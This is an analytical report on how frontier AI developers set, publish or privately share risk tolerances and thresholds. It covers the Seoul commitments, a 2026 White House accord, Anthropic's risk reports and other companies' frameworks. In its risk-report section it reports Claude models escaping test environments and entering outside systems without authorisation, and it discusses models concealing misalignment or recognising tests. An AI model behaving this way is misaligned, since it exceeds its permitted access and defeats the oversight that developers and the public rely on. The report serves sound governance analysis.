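# Publishing or Confidentially Sharing AI Risk Tolerances

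## What a risk tolerance is and who might be told of it

A risk tolerance is the overall level of risk that an organisation commits not to exceed. In advanced artificial intelligence, the organisations that matter most are frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The risks are severe and fall largely on outsiders. Terrorists might use a model to help make a biological weapon, criminals might use one to attack a power grid, or a model might escape its operators' control. A developer that trains or releases such a model accepts some chance of these outcomes, even if it never writes that chance down. If it does, it can publish the figure, share it confidentially with auditors or governments, or keep it inside the company.

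The merits of publishing a risk tolerance or sharing it confidentially depend on what the developer would disclose. People in the field use "tolerance", "threshold" and "limit" loosely, and a company can publish many thresholds without revealing how much risk it accepts.

### Tolerances, thresholds and residual risk

NIST, the US standards institute, describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and its framework for managing AI risk does not prescribe a level. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask for more precision. Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organisation that assesses developers' risk management. They want a tolerance to state a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure,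 they accept a probability for a described scenario, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The period matters because a 1% chance per year grows to nearly 10% over a decade.

Few developers have written down a risk tolerance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies often set their tolerance implicitly, through policies and practices. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that none of twelve companies expressed a tolerance as a probability and a severity.

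A risk threshold is a stated limit beyond which a developer treats a particular risk as unacceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say such a limit might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage not rise by more than Y percentage points. Like many writers on risk, they use "risk tolerance" to mean the same thing. Distinguishing the two terms is useful because a developer faces several risks at once, and the limits on them have to add up. Ten separate risks, each held to 1 in 1,000 per year, together come to about 1 in 100 per year. Koessler and colleagues likewise observe that a threshold covering fewer scenarios should be stricter.

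With a capability threshold, by contrast, the developer promises stronger safeguards once a model has a specified ability. A typical one is the ability to "meaningfully assist novices" in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most common type in use and acknowledges that capabilities are an indirect proxy for risk. The harm from an ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society can defend itself.

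A risk tolerance should be compared with residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A model far above a capability threshold can still be within its developer's tolerance if the safeguards are strong. If the developer set the thresholds badly, a model may exceed the tolerance without reaching any of them.

A risk tolerance also depends on what the developer counts. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count the marginal risk, which is the increase that the model causes. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. The baseline for that increase could be a world without AI, a world with today's models, or a world that includes the models competitors are about to release. With the last baseline, each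 company could justify its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects of the others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice as unresolved, because a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer whose rivals take fewer precautions, while a moving one invites "risk creep". For example, if ten successive models each add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk left by the one before, every release respects a marginal limit of 1 in 10,000, but the total added risk reaches 1 in 1,000. Someone who is told a developer's tolerance therefore learns little from it without also knowing the baseline.

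### How a risk threshold enters a decision

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two routes. On the direct route, which is usual in other industries, a company estimates the risk of a step such as releasing a model and compares the estimate with a threshold it fixed beforehand. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Crossing the threshold might stop the step automatically, or it might only require managers to commission further outside tests or to notify the board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the step.

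On the indirect route, the company uses the risk threshold earlier, to set a capability threshold. It first decides how much risk is too much. It then builds risk models, which trace the steps from an AI model's capabilities to actual harm. It uses them to set the capability threshold at the point where risk would exceed the limit, and to identify the safeguards that would bring risk back under it. From then on, staff test for the capability and do not need to estimate risk again each time. An outsider who reads the resulting policy sees only the capability threshold, and cannot tell whether the company derived it from a carefully chosen number for risk or picked it by feel.

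One argument for risk thresholds is that they are defined by the likelihood and severity of harm to other people, so a company cannot satisfy its policy by guarding against a harmless ability. They can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for biological and cyber risks, which helps a company spend its safety budget where it does the most good. They also tie risk estimates to consequences. They set what counts as acceptable before the results come in, when a company has less reason to judge a given result acceptable. And because they specify an outcome, developers are free to find better or cheaper safeguards as the technology changes.

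Koessler and colleagues weigh this against the difficulty of estimating the risk at all. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. A general-purpose technology also has more consequences than anyone can foresee, so somebody has to decide which ones count. A threshold gives companies a motive to produce low estimates, which is easier to do when the risk is so uncertain. Finally, choosing the level involves judging the value of a life or of future generations, and people deeply disagree about these judgements.

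Unreliable estimates make it hard to show that a model stays within a tolerance, but they don't prevent a company from stating one. The moral difficulty is real, but as Koessler and colleagues reply, companies already make this judgement, without saying so, each time they release a model. The worry about low estimates seems the most serious, because once the acceptable level is fixed, a company may be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk instead of raising the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest outside assessors, checks by regulators, and splitting an estimate into steps so that different people judge each one.

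They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and that companies should for now rely mainly on capability thresholds, using risk thresholds to help set them. The weakness they identified remained two years later. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive numerical minimums for the whole industry. They could build a rough model of expected harm for cyberattacks, but judged the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a number.

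### From a tolerance to indicators and targets

Campos and colleagues describe the indirect route in more operational detail. They treat the tolerance as a budget that a developer must divide among different risks. A company that wants to excel at coding might allot a larger share to cyber misuse and leave less for everything else.

The developer then translates each share into a pair of measurable quantities. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the risk, most often a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how well the developer protects the model against theft or how many times a month users get round its restrictions. For very capable models, Campos and colleagues also want a control indicator that measures positive evidence that the model will not cause harm by itself. If the risk indicator reaches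 a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a set target. A developer that cannot meet the target must pause development until it can.

Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Once a developer has fixed any two of the test score, the security level and the tolerance, the risk model determines the third. An outsider who knew a company's capability threshold, safeguard target and risk model could therefore work out its tolerance, even if the company had never announced it, but could not do so without the risk model. Campos and colleagues complain that developers now define their tolerance through their choice of safeguards, in a way most third parties cannot interpret.

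The example is also out of date. By July 2026, the best models were already solving about 93% of Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as a cyber indicator. Developers have to replace indicators as models improve, but the tolerance behind them can stay the same. Campos and colleagues also acknowledge that developers cannot yet rigorously show with existing methods that meeting a control target keeps risk under a tolerance.

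Campos and colleagues argue that, in principle, a regulator should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as happens in aviation. The tolerance represents what society is willing to accept, they reason, and a company has no special standing to decide that for everyone else. Koessler and colleagues reach the same view because of companies' incentives, since the company collects the revenue from a release while much of the possible harm falls on others. Neither group thinks developers should wait for a regulator to act. In the meantime, Campos and colleagues want companies to set and document a tolerance themselves, consult the public, seek guidance from regulators where they can, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The argument from legitimacy is persuasive about who should choose the tolerance, but it does less to show that a regulator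 could verify compliance, which Koessler and colleagues expect to take a great deal of effort and expertise.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to an attack killing 1,000 people. The numbers are illustrative and are not based on a real company or threat.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Tolerance, as a yearly chance of such an attack | 1 in 10,000, or 0.0001 |
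| Would-be attackers per year | 20 |
| Share of them who use the model | 10% |
| Increase in each user's chance of success | 1 percentage point, or 0.01 |
| Extra attacks per year before safeguards | 20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.02 |
| Reduction that safeguards must achieve | 0.02 ÷ 0.0001 = 200-fold |

The model adds an expected 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years on average, while the developer tolerates one every ten thousand years. In deaths, that is an expected 20 a year against a tolerance of 0.1. Safeguards that removed 99% of the added risk would still leave 0.0002 attacks a year, twice the tolerance, so the developer needs to remove 99.5%. It might do so by cutting the number of attackers who reach the model to a tenth and the help they receive to a twentieth, provided that the people who evade the access checks are not also the ones best able to extract help.

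Now suppose that the developer publishes only a capability threshold, "meaningful help to a novice", and announces that the model has crossed it. The announcement is consistent with the table, but also with a tolerance of 1 in 100, in which case the safeguards need only halve the risk, and with a tolerance of 1 in a million, in which case they must cut it 20,000-fold. The wording also does not specify whether there are 2 would-be attackers or 200, which changes the required reduction by another factor of 100. Two companies could adopt the same wording, get the same test result and accept very different amounts of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the underlying point that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output.

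Righetti (2025) made a calculation of this kind with real evidence in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He supposed that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning an attack. The estimated yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any new safeguards. The 90% ranges were very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the lower figure and 0.15% to 13% for the higher. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much added risk to tolerate. On Righetti's central figures, someone who tolerates an added yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would demand roughly an 85-fold reduction in the added risk, while someone who tolerates 1 in 100 would demand none.

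For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues also multiply the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. Under their central assumptions, a developer whose model can carry out some complete network intrusions could keep the added harm under $1 billion a year only by reducing effective access to about 1.5% of what open online access allows. They offer this figure as a target for auditors to test against and warn that several of the inputs are their own guesses.

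### Four kinds of information and five audiences

The example separates four things that a developer might disclose, and a decision about one of them does not settle the others.

| Kind of information | What it would contain in the example (illustrative figures) |
|---|---|
| The tolerance | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack killing 1,000 people |
| The reasons for it | Why 1 in 10,000 and not 1 in 1,000; how the developer weighed benefits, the cost of safeguards and its own uncertainty |
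| The evidence of compliance | The estimates of 20 attackers, 10% and 1 percentage point, the tests behind them, and the residual risk |
| The safeguards | The filters, account checks, monitoring and security that produce the 200-fold reduction |

The items in the table differ in how much they could help a hostile reader. The sentence in the top row would not help anyone carry out an attack. A detailed account of the filters might help someone get past them, and a full description of the tests might show which step of a plot the model assists most. Writers on security call this an information hazard, a risk that comes from true information spreading to people who can do harm with it. Some evidence of compliance carries little risk, such as the statement "we estimate a residual risk of 1 in 20,000", and some is dangerous, such as the laboratory results behind that statement.

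If a developer shares its risk tolerance without evidence of how large the risk is, nobody can check whether it is staying within the limit it promised. If it shares only the evidence, readers learn how large the risk is but not whether the developer considers it too large.

A developer that publishes its risk tolerance discloses it to everyone, including rivals and attackers, and cannot undo the disclosure. Sharing it with any smaller audience requires some arrangement to keep others from seeing it.

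A government is an unusual recipient because it has some of the information needed to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on the number, abilities and motives of malicious actors. In the example, the developer could try to measure the 1 percentage point in an experiment, but a security service is better placed to supply the figure of 20 attackers. Exchanging information confidentially with a government can therefore improve the estimate as well as expose it to scrutiny.

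External evaluators are outside organisations that test models or review a developer's claims about risk. Auditors have a narrower role: they check claims or practices against a stated standard and give an opinion. An evaluator can measure how much a model helps novices without knowing the developer's tolerance, but an auditor asked by the developer to check whether the model stays within that tolerance needs to know what it is first.

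Developers have a legitimate interest in one another's figures, especially where they measure marginal risk against the models already on the market. But a competitor might use detailed evidence to learn how a model works, or look at a lax tolerance to see how far it can relax its own. Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum let developers share some information without publishing it.

The company's own board is easy to overlook because telling it doesn't seem like disclosure. Campos and colleagues rely on the board to oversee senior managers, who tend to focus on deadlines and short-term performance. If those managers set the tolerance and the board never sees it, the people under the most pressure to release a model decide how much risk is acceptable, and nobody with authority over them can object.

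A developer can share different information with different audiences, in many combinations. Touzet and colleagues sketch one in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the modelling, and regulators compare the results with tolerances set in advance. Regulators would then need both the tolerance and the risk estimate, and auditors would need to see how developers produced the estimate. The scheme could operate whether or not the results are published, and Touzet and colleagues include how to share them in their list of questions that policymakers still have to settle.

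## What developers have promised to disclose and what they publish

Developers have made two joint promises relevant to disclosing their risk tolerances. In May 2024, at the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to be open about them. In September 2026, at the White House, six companies agreed to have outside auditors check their safety controls and report to a board committee. Both promises are voluntary, but the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

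### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework in time for a summit in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains an unofficial copy of the text, which consists of eight commitments numbered I to VIII.

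In Commitment II, the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to check whether a model has breached them, and to monitor how close it is to doing so. They should define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and in line with any international agreements those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

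A closing note to the commitments lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. A company can therefore satisfy Commitment II with a capability threshold without stating how much risk it accepts.

That freedom fits badly with Commitment IV, in which the companies promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. This condition makes much more sense for a limit on risk than for a limit on capability, because safeguards can make misuse less likely without making the model less capable. To apply Commitment IV to a capability threshold, a company must also decide how much risk is acceptable once a model has crossed it, but the text doesn't require the company to state what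 it decided.

In Commitment IV, the companies also make the strongest promise in the document, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risk below the thresholds. The UK government featured this promise in its press release. But an outsider cannot tell when the promise would apply unless the company has said what level of remaining risk it would refuse to accept.

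Companies also promised to assess risk across a model's life, including before deployment and "as appropriate, before and during training", and to consider how well their safeguards work (Commitment I). They promised to explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds (Commitment III), to keep investing in their ability to do this work (Commitment V), and to assign roles and resources for it internally (Commitment VI).

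In Commitment VII, the companies promise public transparency about how they implement Commitments I to VI, including their thresholds and how they chose them. A company may withhold information only if publishing it would add to the risk or give away commercially sensitive details "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

The grammar leaves unclear whether the test of proportion applies to both exceptions. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however slight, justifies secrecy. If it applies to both, a company must weigh the added danger against the value of openness. In either case, the company decides for itself whether an exception applies, because the commitments name nobody to review its judgement.

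A tolerance alone is hard to fit under either exception, because it gives attackers no help and reveals little about how a product works. Test results and details of safeguards fit the first exception much more easily. The Seoul text therefore seems to favour publishing the tolerance while letting a company withhold some of the evidence that it stays within it.

Under Commitment VII, companies that withhold information from the public "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body that those governments appoint, again "as appropriate". This clause is limited because the commitments do not define a trusted actor, and they define the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. The clause therefore gives Britain, which helped to announce the commitments, no claim to an American company's unpublished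 thresholds, even if British people bear some of the risk.

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) examines a further problem, the timing of disclosure, by considering Commitments I and VII together. Before training, a developer has forecasts but no test results for the new model, so the limit it intends to apply is one of the few firm things it could disclose.

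Under Commitment VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The accord has four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. First, companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff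 fix the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the operating teams and the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the issues they raise.

The auditor's findings therefore go to the board committee, and the signatories have not promised to send them anywhere else. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the accord does not require companies to publish audit reports or designate a federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, and what it must report. The public may have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise finds no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

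Such an audit is limited because the auditor has to determine whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. In the previous section's worked example, safeguards that removed 99% of the added risk still left twice as much risk as the tolerance allowed. If the developer had designed them to remove 99%, an auditor would find them operating as intended. An auditor who knew the tolerance could tell the board about the excess risk, but none of the four layers requires the company to set a tolerance or to show the auditor any tolerance it has set.

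The accord could still improve oversight inside a company, because directors would hear from someone other than the managers who want to release the model. How much they hear will depend on arrangements the companies are still making. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. They also agreed to announce a process for implementing the controls, which would not by itself disclose what an auditor found.

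Trump called the accord morally binding, and its signatories accept in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could include rules on reporting. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have signed both the White House accord and the Seoul commitments. They promised public transparency about thresholds in the Seoul commitments and the use of an independent auditor in the accord, but neither document requires an auditor to check a model against a published tolerance.

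### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic publishes the most detailed material on its own view of risk. It issued five versions of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2026 alone. The last of these, published in July, contains four capability thresholds.

| Threshold | What a model would have to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe |
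| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, given extensive access to sensitive assets |
| Automated research | Replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress |

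Some of these contain numbers. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, a team with millions of dollars, and a pool of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists. For automated research, a competitive cost is one within a factor of five of the present cost. Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, effective scale grows ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

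These figures all describe what a model can do or the threat it might add to. None includes the probability that the harm occurs, so they do not amount to a risk tolerance.

Anthropic comes closer to stating a risk tolerance in its recommendations for the whole industry, which appear alongside its thresholds. For known weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. This is a limit on residual risk because it applies after safeguards are in place. But Anthropic does not define "significantly". In the worked example, a reader could take the word to rule out an extra 0.02 attacks a year, an extra 0.0002, or neither.

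The company also does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now expects to continuously meet the recommendation on known weapons but does not guarantee it, and it says it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI that has automated research.

The risk Anthropic will accept depends partly on its competitors, so readers cannot determine its tolerance from the policy alone. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that has reached the automated-research threshold, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall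 reduction of risk, delaying if necessary. Where neither promise applies, such as when competitors are close behind and careless, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to.

Anthropic describes the attackers it worries about, gives its reasons for no longer listing specific controls for future models, and keeps a log of changes. For example, it says it revised the automated-research threshold in July because the earlier wording left unclear what would happen if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down. The threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic thus explains why it places a capability threshold where it does, but it does not explain in the policy why one level of remaining risk would be acceptable and a somewhat higher one would not.

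Anthropic began writing about risk more directly partly because such thresholds are hard to apply. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, to avoid relying only on those judgements.

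### Risk reports and the change from "very low" to "low"

Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also give an overall assessment and say whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

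This partly addresses the baseline problem described in the previous section. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how the comparison affected its decision. If the marginal argument is a major part of the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

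On its website, Anthropic describes the reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But its overall ratings for misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, are in words, not numbers. In an earlier 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at the model's level of capability, but judged that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

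In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By the end of September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. Such incidents are relevant to both halves of a safety argument because they show a model misbehaving and a barrier failing to stop it.

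Anthropic has published its reasoning for the new rating at length. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to pursue a harmful plan unnoticed). Others are that known misalignment will do little expected harm, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards are likely to catch much of what remains. The company also acknowledges that its models might be better at concealment than it believes, that their capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that they might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

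The LessWrong forum commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs how these claims combine. It divides the risk by type of misalignment and treats the risk from each type as a product of factors. For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, the chance that it exists is high because the company has observed examples, but the expected harm and the chance that safeguards fail are both low. Unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to exist, but the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it is only "somewhat low".

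The structure is helpful because a critic can dispute one factor without rejecting the whole assessment. But multiplying ratings like "high" and "low" leaves the size of the risk unclear. If "high" means close to certain and "low" means 1 in 10, then high × low × low is about 1 in 100. If "low" means 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1 in a million. Two readers could therefore accept every word of such an argument and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and Anthropic may not intend its ratings as probabilities at all.

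Readers can still learn from the change in rating that the company thinks risk has risen, and roughly why, but not how much more risk it would accept. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview report that it would need to work faster on safeguards to "keep risks low", and it presents its industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". The published documents are consistent with "low" being the company's tolerance and the August rating having reached the top of the acceptable range. They are also consistent with the company accepting a higher rating if the benefits were large enough, since it decides in each report whether benefits justify the risks.

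Readers also have to trust the company about what it left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the document moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", and had not expected Anthropic to disclose so many of its own mistakes. Under the policy, Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, for public safety or for privacy, but since July it must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. This tells readers when the company has removed a passage from the report, but not when a fact was never included.

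At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Until July, all regular-clearance staff were due to receive the unredacted text, but as the company grew, it decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Once the executives approve the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it with the internal feedback. In some cases, outside reviewers see nearly everything, as the later section on confidential review discusses. Anthropic's policy does not set out a comparable routine for sending unredacted reports to a government, although that is the recipient the Seoul commitments name.

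### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other four developers worded their limits in very different ways in the frameworks they published in 2025. Companies often replace these documents, so the 2025 editions are better evidence of how developers draft limits than of each developer's commitments at the end of 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm before OpenAI could deploy it. A model at the Critical level also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it caused economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk tolerance also needs a probability, which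 OpenAI did not give, and "sufficiently" could mean a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. OpenAI explained how it chose which dangers to track, for instance that the harm had to be plausible, measurable and severe, but not how much risk it would accept.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* used "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. When a model reached one, the company would review a safety case before an external launch. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google DeepMind did not give a number for how much risk is manageable. It described how the capabilities could lead to harm, which explains why a model needs review at those levels but leaves the people who approve the safety case to judge how much risk to tolerate.

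Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 identified catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that might produce them, then classified a model by how much it would contribute to one of those scenarios. If the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out the scenario, the risk was "critical" and Meta would stop development. If it would help significantly but not enable the whole scenario, the risk was "high" and Meta would not release it. These verbal risk levels are closer to a tolerance than a list of dangerous abilities is, because they have consequences attached. But they leave out likelihood, including how many people would want to carry out the scenario.

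xAI's August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* looked most like a numerical commitment. Its criteria for deployment included answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and showing dishonesty in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. Outsiders could check such figures, which is an advantage. But they are rates of behaviour in a test, and estimating the risk of harm from them requires much more information. If a model answers 1 restricted query in 20, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes twenty attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that matters depends on what the answer contains and who is asking. xAI did not derive the figures from any stated amount of harm it would accept.

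| Developer and edition | Form of the limit | Number attached to it | What the developer explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July and August 2026 | Capability thresholds, with verbal ratings of remaining risk | Figures for capability and cost | The threats, its estimates of risk and changes in wording |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability thresholds | Severity of harm | Which dangers it tracked and why |
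| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability thresholds, then a safety case | None for acceptable risk | How the abilities could lead to harm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Verbal risk levels based on threat scenarios | None for acceptable risk | The outcomes and scenarios it considered |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on test results | Rates of unsafe answers and dishonesty | What the tests measured |

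None of the five developers stated in these documents a maximum acceptable probability of a defined harm over a given period. The Seoul commitments did not strictly require one, but they did require each company to explain how it decided on its thresholds. The companies mostly explained why an ability is dangerous, but not why they would accept the risk that remains after adding safeguards.

### Why companies publish capability thresholds

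The pattern extends beyond these five companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42 and Naver. The common elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model), safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment, but not a stated risk tolerance.

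The industry explains this largely on practical grounds. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote many of the frameworks, concedes that capability thresholds track risk only indirectly, but a company can test for an ability before release without estimating how many attackers there are. The Forum also treats the baseline for marginal risk as unsettled, so two members might publish the same percentage and mean different things by it.

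These are good reasons for using capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions, but weaker ones for publishing nothing about acceptable risk. A company already judges how much risk is acceptable when it releases a model. It could publish that judgement as a range or in words it defines, along with the baseline it used.

### What the scoring studies measure

Two projects have graded these documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. The overall grade is weak evidence of how a company handles risk tolerances, because a company can raise it by doing well on whistleblowing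 policy or research without ever stating how much risk it accepts.

Stelling and colleagues looked more narrowly at the text of twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, grouped under identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%, because on some criteria all twelve were weak.

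Setting a risk tolerance was one of those criteria. Companies scored low on it because none gave both a probability and a severity, and even a carefully written capability threshold earns little credit as a substitute. Among the frameworks described above, OpenAI's comes closest to an exception. Its definition of severe harm gives a severity and could become a full tolerance if the company added a probability and a time period.

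Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, the organisation behind the proposal by Campos and colleagues that developers should state their tolerance in exactly this form. The low marks therefore partly reflect a disagreement about method between SaferAI and the companies. A reader who thinks that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be useful will care less about a missing number than about a missing explanation. The connection to SaferAI does not make the finding wrong, and anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

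Scoring a framework also has limits, because the company may not keep the promises in it or may take precautions it never wrote down. Scorers can see that Anthropic promises to share its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, but not whether it did. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review roughly once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but the review will not assess whether the resulting level of risk was acceptable.

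A score for a public document also cannot show what a company shares in private, and the Seoul commitments allow some private sharing. A developer could have a numerical tolerance that its board approved and its home government has seen, and still score almost nothing on this criterion, the same as a company with no tolerance at all. To tell the two apart, someone outside the company would have to see its internal documents, or the company would have to publish the number.

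## Arguments for publishing tolerances

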